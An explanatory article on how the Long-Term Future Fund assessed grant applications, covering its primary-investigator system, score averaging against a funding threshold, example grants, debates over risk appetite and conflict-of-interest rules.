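# How the Long-Term Future Fund judged grants: one primary investigator and a committee vote

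## The fund and the applications it had to judge

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and gave mostly small grants to people working to reduce catastrophic risks, above all those from advanced artificial intelligence. From 2017 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds, which housed it. The fund assigned each application to one committee member, the primary investigator, who studied and scored it. Other members could then add their own scores, and the grant passed if the average beat a threshold. In 2026 the fund managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they would step back and close the fund. The LTFF no longer takes applications or donations, and EA Funds' notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs visitors to a successor, the Transformative AI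 Fund.

### Purpose, money and people

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that the effects of present choices on future generations deserve great weight. In a public question session in December 2020, the fund said it aimed to improve the long-term course of civilisation by making grants that address global catastrophic risks, especially those from advanced AI and pandemics. It also wanted to promote longtermist ideas. Over its last few years, its work became mostly about AI. Three sister funds within EA Funds covered global development, animal welfare and the infrastructure of effective altruism.

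The fund's money came from small and large donors and arrived unevenly. Early in 2019, an unexpected gift of about $715,000 arrived after the application window closed, and the fund reopened applications for two weeks. In the fund's *May 2021* report, the managers wrote that they could spend $3–8 million that year, compared with $1.4 million in 2020, and that they had asked another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for $1–1.5 million towards the gap. Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, gave directly to the Long-Term Future Fund until 2023. It then switched to a temporary matching scheme, adding two dollars to each dollar from other donors, because the fund's managers wanted more independence from it. All the money the fund raised under its own name went to grantees, and it raised its running costs separately.

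The LTFF's fund managers were the members of its committee, who investigated applications and voted on them. In 2019 and 2020 they were volunteers. Oliver Habryka, who joined the committee in 2018 and was still a member at the closure, said in 2019 that pay would make little difference to almost anyone on it, because they had already given up most of their earning potential to work in the field. By 2025 most grantmakers at EA Funds were part-time contractors, and the whole organisation had two full-time employees. Fund managers typically spent three to ten hours a week on LTFF work.

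Committee members spent the rest of the week working in the field. When Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal joined in 2020, Gleave was a doctoral student in technical AI safety at Berkeley and Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts. The Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 report says the committee had looked for people with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research so that it could examine applications in those areas more carefully. In 2026 the fund argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time in contact with research and organisation-building to form deep views of their own, so it relied on people who mostly did the kind of work it funded.

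One of the fund managers served as fund chair. At first, the chair's only extra duty was assigning applications to colleagues. The chair later also tracked deadlines and checked colleagues' decisions.

Formally, the committee only recommended grants. Its parent organisation, which for most of the fund's life was either the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) or the charity CEA then belonged to, ran due diligence on each recommendation and paid out the money. The Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report describes this as checking whether a grant fit CEA's charitable objectives and whether the payment was logistically feasible. Habryka guessed that one or two of the round's 23 recommendations would fail the check. The parent could easily make most grants. Payments to individuals and for-profit companies were legally harder, as were grants for work close to policy, and many of the grants the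 managers liked best were of these kinds.

### The typical application

In its November 2020 round, the fund granted up to $355,000 to ten projects. Nine of the grants went to individuals, and five were for less than $33,000. Lee Sharkey received $44,668 to spend the year between a master's degree and a doctorate working on methods for monitoring the inner workings of artificial agents as they run. Maximilian Negele received $3,579 to study how long universities, foundations and Catholic orders tend to last. Grants in the spring of 2021 ranged more widely, from $2,491 for writing a paper or blog post to $250,000 for a PhD. Over the fund's lifetime, the average grant is a little over $42,000.

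Applicants like these seldom had a track record in the work they proposed. Many wanted to switch research fields or carry out a single project. Gleave pointed out in the December 2020 session that employers have good reason to avoid people who might or might not turn out to be excellent, because firing someone hurts morale and a trial period takes up supervisors' time. Funding such people to work independently for a while would give them something to show.

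When the LTFF began, hardly anyone else made grants in AI safety. Even in 2026, EA Funds observed that many institutional funders did not handle sums as small as $25,000, although a first grant of that size often determines whether a pilot project runs. Sometimes other funding was available, but not soon enough. Richard Ngo, a research engineer at the AI company DeepMind, applied for a Cambridge PhD after the funding deadline had passed and would have had to wait a year for university money. The fund offered him up to $150,000 outside its normal cycle.

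All this makes an application hard to judge, and the cost of judging it is high relative to the small sum requested. In 2019, Habryka roughly estimated the administrative part of that cost. About one and a half people at CEA handled the logistics for fewer than 100 grants a year, at a yearly cost to the movement of some $250,000, including what they could have earned elsewhere. That gave an average overhead of $2,000–3,000 per grant, and perhaps $1,000–2,000 for each additional one, not counting the fund managers' own time. An overhead of $2,000 adds a fifth to the cost of a $10,000 grant and triples the cost of a $1,000 grant, and the fund at that time turned away requests below $10,000. A commenter objected that a $5,000 grant might easily do $50,000 worth of good, so the managers should simply count the $2,000 as part of the price. The strict minimum did not last, and three of the ten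 grants of November 2020 were under $10,000.

The same arithmetic limits how much time the fund can spend studying an application. In 2019, Habryka listed common reasons for rejection, one of which was that the plan looked good but he could not assess the applicant without spending a lot of time. Habryka and Gleave agreed in 2020 that their light process suited small grants but gave too little accountability for large ones. If an organisation they seeded had grown to need $1 million a year, Habryka did not think the fund could have evaluated it well enough to justify the money.

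Gleave wrote in 2021 that he often hesitated to fund PhDs because the strongest candidates can usually get money from governments, universities or their supervisors, so a fund like the LTFF disproportionately attracts people whom others have rejected. An investigator therefore had to find out why an applicant had come to the fund. The answer was reassuring for the $250,000 PhD, because the applicant, Amon Elders, was ineligible for most of the usual British sources and ended up with five offers.

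Most of the evidence available to the fund was other people's judgement. The largest grant in the November 2020 round, $100,000, went to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of how to align advanced AI with human aims. Habryka admitted in the fund's report on that round that he did not fully understand the research agenda. He knew some of Kosoy's other work, but relied mainly on references from researchers at two institutes and several independent researchers, almost all of whom thought the approach worth pursuing. Bergal sent Sharkey's proposal to AI safety researchers, including specialists in the relevant subfield. The weight of a reference also depended on how well the investigator knew the referee. In 2019, the economist Tyler Cowen recommended one applicant. Habryka respected Cowen's judgement from a distance, but gave the recommendation less weight because he did not know how freely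 Cowen made them.

### From one decision-maker to an assigned investigator

Such a fund has to decide how many people should review each application, and the LTFF tried three arrangements. One person can decide alone, which takes one reading per application. Every member can also read every application, which would take nearly 500 readings with the almost 100 applications and five fund managers of early 2019. Or one member can study each application closely and the others can vote with the help of that member's findings. This takes about 100 close readings, or about twenty per member, plus the time the others spend on their votes.

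The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched four funds in February 2017 and put one person in charge of each. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy ran both the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund for movement-building. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) described a division of labour in which a few people would research donations in depth and everyone else could defer to them. All the managers came from Open Philanthropy or the charity evaluator GiveWell, and CEA conceded that this might reduce the variety of perspectives across the funds. The first allocations were presented as individual decisions. In EA Funds' *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, Elie Hassenfeld, who ran the global health fund, wrote in the first person about where he planned to send its money.

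By the following year donors were restless. *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), published that July, reported that as of April neither of Beckstead's funds had made a grant since January. In the autumn CEA replaced the single manager of each fund with a team, and acknowledged that it did so largely because of feedback from donors and the community. Matt Fallshaw chaired the LTFF's first committee, with Helen Toner, Matt Wage, Alex Zhu and Habryka as members and Beckstead as an adviser. In *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, CEA said it expected the teams to put more effort into each grant, explain their decisions publicly in more detail, and reach more of the community through their members' separate networks. It thought the largest risk was plausibly that a team would fail to agree or develop bad group dynamics, so it let each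 team choose how to make decisions. The LTFF considered approval voting, in which members mark every option they find acceptable. Hassenfeld continued to manage his fund alone, as "something of a control group".

The new committee at first had everyone review every application. For the April 2019 round, Habryka explained under the report, the managers listed all applications in a spreadsheet with a column for each member and adviser to score them from −5 to +5. They read and voted mostly independently. Then they met by video to discuss every application that at least one of them favoured, followed up with applicants and referees, and revised their votes. Some members disliked the result, and Habryka thought the method favoured grants that everybody found vaguely good but nobody found exciting. Midway through the review they switched to budgets. Each manager proposed how to spend 15 per cent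 of the money, largely at his or her own discretion unless a colleague vetoed a grant. Each also proposed how to spend a further 45 per cent, and the committee added up these proposals until the money ran out. The second method gave almost the same list as the first, with one grant added and one dropped.

In August 2019 the committee was still undecided between votes and budgets. A fund manager's reply in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* describes the same shared spreadsheet, where every member could vote and had a veto. Neither account mentions an investigator assigned beforehand. The closest equivalent was the member who explained a grant to donors in the public write-up, usually the one most excited about it, in both the April report and the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report. That role was settled through discussion of the grant, whereas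 a primary investigator takes on an application before anyone knows whether it is any good.

The fund introduced the assigned role of primary investigator at some point between those accounts and 2023. The 2020 and 2021 reports name individual managers above each explanation, but they also show broad voting. For example, five of the six managers scored one grant in the spring of 2021. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund briefly described the settled procedure and called the role "Principal Investigator". By then EA Funds also considered the arrangement good practice for its other funds, with one to three colleagues adding their views to the investigator's.

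The fund kept its procedure for judging grants while its managers and organizational home changed. Wage became chair in mid-2019, as CEA announced in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)*. In early 2021, EA Funds appointed Bergal to succeed him, with Habryka and Gleave as the other regular members. Under Bergal, the fund stopped holding three application rounds a year and accepted applications at any time. EA Funds had separated from CEA in 2020 so that each could focus on fewer things, though both stayed within the same charity, Effective Ventures.

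When Effective Ventures began to wind down, EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) merged again, with a target date of 1 July 2025. EA Funds moved eight-figure sums a year across several countries with very little operational expertise, and its leaders judged that it had the best chance of surviving inside CEA. Fund managers would continue to recommend grants, and CEA's staff would do the legal and financial checks. In CEA's *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, the leaders of both organizations said they would consider renaming any fund whose staff or way of working changed sharply, and that the LTFF was the most likely candidate.

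## From application to decision: assignment, investigation, scores and vote

### Assignment and investigation

An application to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began with a form that the fund tried to keep short. In the question session of December 2020, the fund first told applicants with a well-developed project to allow 30–60 minutes, then corrected this to one to four hours. Further polishing would probably not help them. The form asked how the project would achieve its aims, who would work on it and which referees the fund could contact. Applicants did not have to warn their referees in advance.

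The fund screened out about 40 per cent of applications as out of scope or clearly too weak. Some had nothing to do with the long-term future, such as a request to support a local recycling charity, and read as if the applicant had sent the same text to many funders. In 2020, the fund accepted roughly 15–30 per cent of the applications that were not obvious rejections.

The fund chair assigned each remaining application to one fund manager, the primary investigator. The investigator read it closely so the other managers didn't have to, and was responsible for calling the referees and answering the applicant. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, estimated that the time the chair spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its investigator had been on the fund.

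The investigator read the application in detail and often interviewed the applicant or sent questions. Sometimes the investigator also read the applicant's earlier work, called referees or consulted outside experts. At the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund with a very similar procedure, managers chose whom to consult based on what they were most unsure about. They consulted about three outsiders for each grant they approved, sometimes none and often more than five, and asked them to keep the application confidential. By a rough estimate, that fund spent one hour of work per $10,000 granted. By Bergal's count, the LTFF made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023, an average of roughly $34,600. At the Infrastructure Fund's rate, a grant of that size would have taken about three and a half hours of work.

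Investigators had to judge whether the project would matter for the long-term future if it went well, and whether the applicant would do it well. Bergal told the December 2020 session that, obvious misfits aside, most rejections came from doubts about the project itself. An applicant might propose an unpromising way to study a good question, or solve one part of a problem when the real obstacle lay elsewhere. To assess someone with a doctorate in another technical field, Bergal considered how impressive their work was by that field's standards, what the referees thought, whether the proposal showed an understanding of the topic, and how the applicant came across in conversation. Bergal set a lower bar for paying a capable person to try AI safety research than for funding a specific piece of research, because success could lead to a whole career of useful work.

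The investigator also considered how much to offer. The fund sometimes offered more than the applicant had requested, and in 2023 it told a commenter that it fairly regularly offered less when a smaller sum would make a grant worthwhile. But applicants often found a 20 per cent cut unattractive, given their other options. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, fund manager Zhang (2023) described a recurring dispute over stipends. The usual policy was to pay 70 per cent of what the applicant could earn elsewhere. For a graduate student in computer science, this was far more than universities normally pay, and the managers disagreed about whether to follow their own policy or the academic norm.

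### The write-up and the vote

After the investigation, the primary investigator wrote a brief summary and gave the application a score from −5 to +5. The strongest endorsement was +5, 0 meant no impact, and a negative score meant the project would do harm. Each application had an automatically generated document containing the original text, the references, the correspondence and the managers' discussion.

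Colleagues could then score the application too. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), run by members of the same team, uses the same procedure, and its *Our grantmaking process* specifies that colleagues should read both the application and the investigator's assessment. They don't have to repeat the investigation, but their scores are less independent than those of April 2019, when LTFF members read and voted mostly on their own. If a write-up misses a weakness, its readers will probably miss it too, so three high scores may rest on one person's reading.

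By default, EA Funds gave a committee five days to vote after the investigator put an application forward, or less if the decision was urgent. Voting was optional for everyone except the investigator. The average excluded colleagues who did not vote, rather than counting them as zeros. Managers with a conflict of interest recused themselves. Close or important decisions received more scores. If only the investigator had looked at an application, the chair reviewed it too.

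Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, concluded in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) that the LTFF had "a good basic process" for selecting among its applicants, and recommended it as a top-rated fund. That conclusion was about the process and does not measure how the grants turned out.

### A threshold instead of a ranked list

A grant passed if its average score was higher than the funding threshold. This allowed the LTFF to decide each application separately and to spend more when the applications were better. An alternative was to rank applications and fund them from the top until the money ran out, much as the committee had done with its combined budgets in April 2019. With this method, a fund pays for poor projects in a weak round and turns away good ones in a strong round. It also needs a complete list of applications, which a fund without deadlines never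 has.

In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund said it generally funded anything above its threshold without explicitly considering how much money it had. This let the managers estimate how much to raise. The fund then held about $315,000 and had been spending about $1.5 million a year, but the latest round had brought unusually many strong applications. One manager's median guess was that the fund could spend $2 million over the next year without lowering its threshold. Two colleagues also made estimates. One agreed, and the other put the figure slightly above $1.5 million.

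Over longer periods, the amount of money available did affect the standard, as the fund would lower its threshold after a windfall and raise it in a shortage. It evened out its spending over months but did not try to save across years, because the managers did not consider themselves experts on when longtermist money should be spent, they could not invest it as boldly as individuals or large foundations could, and donors had complained in the past about funds that left money unspent.

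The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, shows how the funding threshold depended on the budget. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, ranked six months of applications by average score and added up their costs from the top. A budget of roughly $5 million for the next six months corresponded to a threshold of 2.5, and $7.5 million to a threshold of 2.0. The fund had much less than either amount, and its threshold was 2.9. Parikh did this to show donors what extra money would buy, but a fund manager could use the same list to choose a threshold that fits a budget. Some applications at the time fell between the old threshold and the new one. The fund held them in the hope of more donations or tried to interest other grantmakers in them.

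The August 2023 post gives the threshold as 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 after that. The first increase came in the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which left less money for the whole field. These figures don't quite match the December 2020 session, in which a manager gave the threshold as 2.5 and counted any application scoring at least 2.0 as good. Perhaps the fund lowered its threshold in between. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, suggested in that session that it might come down a bit further, and Zhang recalled that the fund tried to match Open Philanthropy's standard in 2021 and 2022. But neither account mentions such a change, and the later one may be a simplification. The same number may also have represented different standards, since the fund warned in 2020 that its scores were not directly comparable over time.

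Scores were also less informative than one might expect from an eleven-point scale. The Long-Term Future Fund explained in August 2023 that managers generally tried to judge how likely an application was to reach the threshold, rather than its expected cost-effectiveness, and scored less precisely once an application was clearly above or below the line. A project with a 4.5 was therefore not necessarily better than one with a 3.5, and nobody could infer how much better it was. This approach is sensible when the only decision is yes or no, but it makes the scores much less useful for other purposes, including Parikh's ranking, which is least reliable for the very best and very worst applications. It would also make it harder to use the scores to check later whether high-scoring grants had achieved more.

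### What the average rewards

The scores in this table are invented. The investigator's score comes first in each row. An average must exceed the threshold to pass. The last column uses the EA Infrastructure Fund's rule, which by default counted the investigator's score twice.

| Scores | Average | Threshold 2.5 | Threshold 2.9 | Average with investigator counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 2.5 | 2.83 | passes | fails | 3.13 |
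| 5, 2, 2, 2 | 2.75 | passes | fails | 3.20 |
| 5, 2, 2, −1 | 2.00 | fails | fails | 2.60 |
| 4 | 4.00 | passes | passes | 4.00 |
| 4, 1 | 2.50 | fails | fails | 3.00 |

Because scores are averaged, a project can pass even when most voters score it below the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, a project scored 5, 2, 2 and 2 passes with an average of 2.75, though it would lose a majority vote. In 2020, Vollmer considered this close to ideal because one very excited manager could get a grant approved as long as the others were not strongly against it.

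Strong opposition weighs even more than enthusiasm. If one of the lukewarm colleagues gives −1 instead of 2, the average falls to 2.0 and the grant fails. The highest possible score, 5, is only 2.1 points above the threshold of 2.9, while the lowest, −5, is 7.9 points below it. It therefore takes four scores of 5 to outweigh a single −5, so one manager in a committee of four can veto a grant by giving it −5.

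The result also depends on how many people vote. With a threshold of 2.9, an application with a single vote of 4 passes, but a second vote of 1 would lower the average to 2.5 and make it fail, even though 1 is a positive score. Any second vote of 1.8 or less would have the same effect. A colleague who mildly likes a project may therefore help it most by not voting, and the outcome could depend on whether a colleague had time to read the application that week.

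Managers might also be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose an investigator honestly rates a project at 3.5 and expects two colleagues to give it 2.5 each. The average would be 2.83, just short of 2.9, but the investigator can raise it to 3.33 by giving a 5. The fund's accounts of its voting include no example of this, and colleagues who read the write-up next to the score had some chance of noticing. Differences in temperament can have a similar effect without any bad faith. If one manager gives 4s freely and another rarely goes above 3, a plain average does not correct for the difference, and an applicant's chances depend partly on which manager gets the application.

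The Infrastructure Fund's double weight makes this dependence stronger. It raises the score in the first example from 2.83 to 3.13, enough to pass at 2.9. A good argument for it is that the investigator knows the application best. But if only one colleague votes, the investigator's score makes up two-thirds of the result, which lets an application pass with a 4 from the investigator and a 1 from the colleague.

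The Animal Welfare Fund, another sister fund, gave more weight to second opinions. It also assigned each application to a secondary reviewer, whom the primary reviewer asked for input before scoring. All managers without a conflict of interest then voted, and the committee mainly discussed applications close to its threshold of 2.5. A secondary reviewer can catch a mistake before the rest of the committee reads the assessment. However, this takes a second person's time on every application, and the fund screened out fewer than 5 per cent of applications at the start.

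### Applications near the threshold

In November 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published ten examples of narrowly rejected applications, for sums from $7,000 to $130,000. It based each example on one to three real applications but invented the details to protect the applicants. In one, a software engineer with seven years at prominent technology companies asked for $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety. The grant would have replaced half of the engineer's salary while they took courses, ran experiments on a Go-playing program and interviewed for jobs. The engineer had changed careers successfully before and helped to run a local effective altruism group. In another, a researcher asked for $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models. The researcher had two workshop papers and an earlier LTFF grant that had gone fairly well, but its results were not among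 the top 5 per cent of the previous year's.

Neither example contains an obvious flaw. The fund called all ten promising and said it rejected them for lack of money. It added in the comments that grants just above the threshold looked much the same, and that quality no longer dropped sharply around the threshold as it had in the past. With applications so alike, half a point from one colleague could decide whether one was funded.

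A year later, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* presented nine more fictionalised cases, this time mixing narrow rejections with narrow approvals. The smallest was $6,000 for someone with a full-time industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable programs. The largest was $175,000 for three years of doctoral work on predicting the behaviour of AI systems. The post did not reveal which had been approved, and a commenter complained. Donors could see what kind of project their money might support, but they could not use the cases to work out how the managers decided which projects to fund.

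In the August 2023 post, Zhang described a common type of applicant: a student or recent graduate of a leading university, with some sign of commitment and above-average ability, who wanted to do independent research that the managers did not find compelling. Zhang thought the median application of this type would score a little below 2.5 and just above the threshold used before November 2022. The same proposal could therefore have succeeded in the summer of 2022 and failed a year later.

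### Due diligence and payment

After the vote, the parent organisation did due diligence, mainly on charity law. Almost all approved applications pass this check at the ARM Fund, and Habryka expected similarly few failures at the LTFF in 2019. If the parent could not make a grant, the fund could refer the applicant to private donors if the applicant agreed. A manager who had served for two rounds by December 2020 could not recall a case in that time that the fund had been unable to pay for.

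The legal limits may have had more effect than such a low failure rate suggests, because managers can anticipate them. The manager who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's 2026 closure announcement admitted in it to having gradually adjusted which grants to consider, based on what the Centre for Effective Altruism could handle. Managers may therefore have ruled out some unusual proposals long before anyone checked them against charity law.

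Successful applicants signed the paperwork, received the money and later had to report how they had spent it. Those who wanted a renewal applied again, and the fund examined their earlier work in detail.

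## Relying on one investigator's judgment: risk, error and conflicts of interest

The other fund managers mostly knew an application through the primary investigator's write-up. This worked well when the investigator knew something about the applicant or field that colleagues could not quickly learn, but it also meant that nobody else was well placed to notice when the investigator was wrong.

### Knowledge that is hard to pass on

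In the comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Habryka argued that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will do the most good, even if they can't easily convey their evidence, and then explain what they can and look for counterarguments. Much of his own evidence came from having worked with people. He learned more from a few hours of solving a problem with someone than from an interview, where applicants try to seem competent and he has to find out whether they are.

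Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 to work on impact measures, which are formal rules meant to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka doubted that this research would make much progress on the central problems of AI safety. But he liked how Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks, asked for criticism early and produced new results quickly. Researchers he trusted were also excited about the work, and he thought he would not have recommended the grant without their endorsement. An investigator who looked only at the research topic, or who asked nobody else, might well have rejected him.

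Three other grants from the same round are harder to judge. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, who were all doing independent research on basic concepts in AI safety. Zhu's stated reasons were that their research directions were promising and that every conversation with them was instructive. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, would assess the quality of the work afterwards. If Zhu was right, these were the kind of people a more conventional funder would miss. But a colleague could not evaluate the grants from those reasons alone, and had to decide whether to trust Zhu's judgment.

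Managers also had differing tastes that had little to do with the particular applicant. Gleave told the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 session that it is hard to do great work alone, and wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. Some colleagues worried more about bad incentives in established organisations, especially universities, and were more willing to fund independent researchers. In 2023, another manager admitted to voting lower than the rest of the fund on projects about biological risks. Applicants could not know which of these views their assigned investigator would hold.

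In 2019, Habryka sent feedback to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group. He praised a paper on the probability of nuclear war but said he was too unsure about policy outreach to recommend the institute strongly. The institute replied that someone with policy expertise should have reviewed that part, and suggested that the fund use outside peer reviewers. It also cited studies of science funding in which researchers perceived a bias against interdisciplinary proposals, with some evidence that they were right. Habryka answered that his was one of five votes and that he had written the feedback because he had the time, not because he knew the most about policy. He had been mildly in favour, so his colleagues' doubts mattered more, but the institute had not seen them.

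### The April 2019 grants

The April 2019 round, in which the committee recommended 23 grants worth $923,150, showed donors the managers' personal judgement in unusual detail. Before switching to personal budgets, the committee relied on scores and discussion, and nearly every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters. The switch allowed the five members' own choices to account for up to 75 per cent of the money, but it barely changed the list of grants.

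The vote had apparently blocked few projects that a single member badly wanted to fund. But by the time the managers switched to individual budgets, they had already spent weeks discussing the same applications. They might have chosen quite differently if each had received a budget on the first day.

The grant that drew the longest argument was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to about 650 participants in two mathematics olympiads for school students. The book is a fan-fiction novel of about 2,000 pages that tries to teach scientific reasoning, and a set of four hardbacks cost up to $43. Habryka argued that many of the best people in the field had come to it through the book, and that olympiad participants were unusually able and still free to change direction. He called the team the weakest part of the argument, since he didn't know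 Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement.

One critic wanted evidence that giving a novel to olympiad students was among the best uses of $28,000. The critic argued that introductions to effective altruism were cheaper, that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer was free, and that a newcomer who saw the grant would doubt the movement's rigour. Habryka replied that the aim was to help the students think better, and that trying to recruit schoolchildren into a movement would be wrong. He added that the olympiad organisers had read the novel and wanted to hand it out, but would not have handed out the alternatives. He expected his write-up to show someone who knew the field why he had made the decision, but not to convince an independent observer, and the critic thought donors were entitled to more than that.

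Commenters also questioned a $20,000 grant to someone who had burned out at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. One complained that organisations had a history of holding members of the San Francisco Bay Area community to a lower standard. CFAR received $150,000, the largest grant of the round, although Habryka had significant concerns about its future. Asked why he had not attached conditions, he said that changes which look easy from outside are often hard for good reasons, and that conditions give a grantee an incentive to do the minimum and become less open.

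A commenter who read more than 180 comments found that several people had raised unresolved objections to four grants, which were worth $138,000, or 15 per cent of the money. The same commenter credited the fund with finding 20 grants that individual donors and larger funders would have missed, a number reached simply by excluding the three grants that went to established organisations. That count is a reasonable measure of how unusual the round was, but it doesn't measure how well the projects went.

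The fund made some concessions on openness. Habryka offered to suggest clearer wording about risky grants for the fund's website, although the page already warned donors that the fund backed early-stage projects. In its September 2020 report, the fund promised to explain its process better, partly because donors and applicants had asked it to. One result was the question session that December.

### Consensus or enthusiasm

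By then, some people thought the fund had become too careful. Zhang, who joined the fund about a year later, told the December 2020 session that none of the grants in that year's three reports looked obviously bad, and that only one seemed fairly clearly mistaken. This was suspicious because donors had been told that the fund could assess uncertain projects that they could not judge themselves. If its managers were using private knowledge, some of their choices should have puzzled outsiders.

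Zhang pointed to a rule at Open Philanthropy, where about half of a grantmaker's grants needed the clear support of its two leaders, Holden Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. Another 40 per cent had to be ones they could imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10 per cent were at the grantmaker's discretion. Zhang wanted the Long-Term Future Fund to adopt a similar or slightly bolder rule.

Gleave argued for making decisions that donors can understand, because organisations generally work better when others can hold them to account, which is impossible if nobody can follow their reasoning. Donors who know less than the managers will also reasonably give less to a fund whose decisions they cannot follow, so a fund that makes slightly better but opaque grants may do less good overall. Gleave suggested offering donors a choice between a fund based on trust and a safer one whose grants are easier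 to explain. In the meantime, the managers sometimes referred projects that needed a lot of context to private donors.

Habryka agreed with Zhang. He thought that pressure towards safer grants had greatly reduced the fund's expected value, and he regretted Zhu's departure for this reason. Vollmer called the averaging rule "near-optimal" but still thought the fund might be slightly too risk-averse. These views are compatible because a voting rule can only help an unusual project if somebody gives it a high score, and a manager who expects angry comments may never do so.

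Assigning each application to one investigator also made it less likely that an unusual project would reach a manager who saw its promise. Suppose each of five managers independently has a 20 per cent chance of recognising that promise. The chance that at least one does is 67 per cent if all five study the application, but only 20 per cent if one manager chosen at random studies it. Using a single investigator also protects against excessive optimism. If each manager has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a bad project for a great one, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 per cent with five readers, but only 10 per cent with one. A chair who knows which manager understands which subject can improve on these odds, and much of the case for a single investigator depends on the chair doing this well.

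### Disagreements and possible harm

Zhang said in 2023 that some research projects seemed exciting to one manager and useless to another. Managers also differed on how much an applicant's good past work or strong references should count when nobody found the project's reasoning persuasive. They disagreed too about applications with both a large possible benefit and a large possible harm, such as those from people with warning signs in their past or for work in a sensitive field. A colleague added that disagreement was more common over governance, public outreach and forecasting, where a grant's effect is less direct than in technical research.

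In 2019, Habryka thought that if the fund knew nothing about an applicant beyond the form, and the plan required real skill, an investigator needed at least five and often ten more hours for interviews and references. Without that work, he expected the average such grant to do more harm than good. He sometimes rejected a promising plan because the applicant had overlooked a danger and explaining it would take too much time. In other cases the fund could reduce the risk. For example, it gave Tessa Alexanian $26,250 for a meeting of biotechnology companies, amateur biologists and biosecurity researchers, and put her in touch with experienced people who could help the meeting go well.

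Some harms are easy to miss because the project looks useful. In 2023 a fund manager was reluctant to fund a new group in an area where several groups would get in each other's way, such as persuading California's government to require reports of certain AI failures. The same manager disliked groups taking names that cover a whole field, since such names discourage others from entering it. The fund had no formal process or software for protecting dangerous information in applications, and a manager suspected it would be a bad place to evaluate very sensitive proposals.

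In the 2019 discussion, a fund manager recommended that any grantmaking body have at least three people so that it would catch the possible harms of a grant. The manager thought a group of six or more would be better split into two independent teams. By 2023, the fund's committee was large enough, but only one investigator and the chair looked at most applications, so the fund often fell short of the three-person minimum.

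A single investigator may also not know why other people have turned a project down. This is a form of adverse selection, in which the projects still available to a funder are worse than they look because better-informed funders have already passed on them. *Select Examples of Adverse Selection in Longtermist Grantmaking* describes cases drawn mostly from Zhang's personal experience at the LTFF. Many of these projects later received money from other grantmakers or private donors, so the next funder did not necessarily know about an earlier rejection. Because the post is a selection of examples, it cannot show how common the problem was, and a later grant does not prove that either funder was right. But the cases suggest that investigators could take the easy precaution of asking colleagues and other funders about an applicant before the vote, even if those people will never read the application.

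### Conflicts of interest in a small field

The people best able to judge an applicant had often worked, lived or socialised with them. Srinivasan, for example, had been chief technology officer of a software company he founded with Zhu, as Zhu stated in the public write-up. When a commenter complained in 2019 that the managers probably shared a Bay Area social network, Habryka replied that he was the only one who lived there and that CEA had chosen the team for its separate networks. Separate networks gave the fund access to more applicants, but each manager was still just as close to the people they knew.

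Habryka (2020) published a draft policy on conflicts of interest in *Request for Feedback*. According to the draft, many grants would go to people with whom managers had a past relationship, so it required few recusals and a lot of disclosure. The table also includes CEA's draft rules on a manager's own organisation.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the drafts required |
|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual partner, now or within the past year; close relative | Recusal |
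| Earlier partner, if the relationship was substantial; a partner's other partner | Public disclosure if the manager took part and the fund made the grant |
| Housemate | Same |
| Close friend or partner who worked for the applicant or received money from them | Same |
| Close friend, at about four hours together a month; partner in a project involving at least $10,000 or more than 50 hours of work | Disclosure, no recusal |
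| Other friend | Nothing |
| Manager's own organisation, including an employer from the past 12 months | No proposing, supporting or voting for the grant; neutral answers to questions allowed |

Several commenters found this too lax. One wanted managers to recuse themselves from grants to close friends and active collaborators. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in April 2019, asked why the person who knew the applicant could not provide information and let someone else decide. Habryka answered that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and those managers were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. He said the whole committee could realistically spend no more than an hour on a grant. If the expert stepped out, the others would either reject the project or take the expert's word for it, in which case their votes would only express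 trust in a colleague who was officially not involved.

Larks, who wrote a yearly comparison of AI safety charities, replied that the policy would achieve nothing if the conflicted manager still effectively made the decision, and that other managers should do their own research and decide. In May 2020 Vollmer also argued for recusal, because it would force colleagues to look harder while still letting the conflicted manager supply information. Habryka objected that in his experience people who recuse themselves stop arguing for a grant, so managers would have a reason to avoid getting to know the projects they found most promising.

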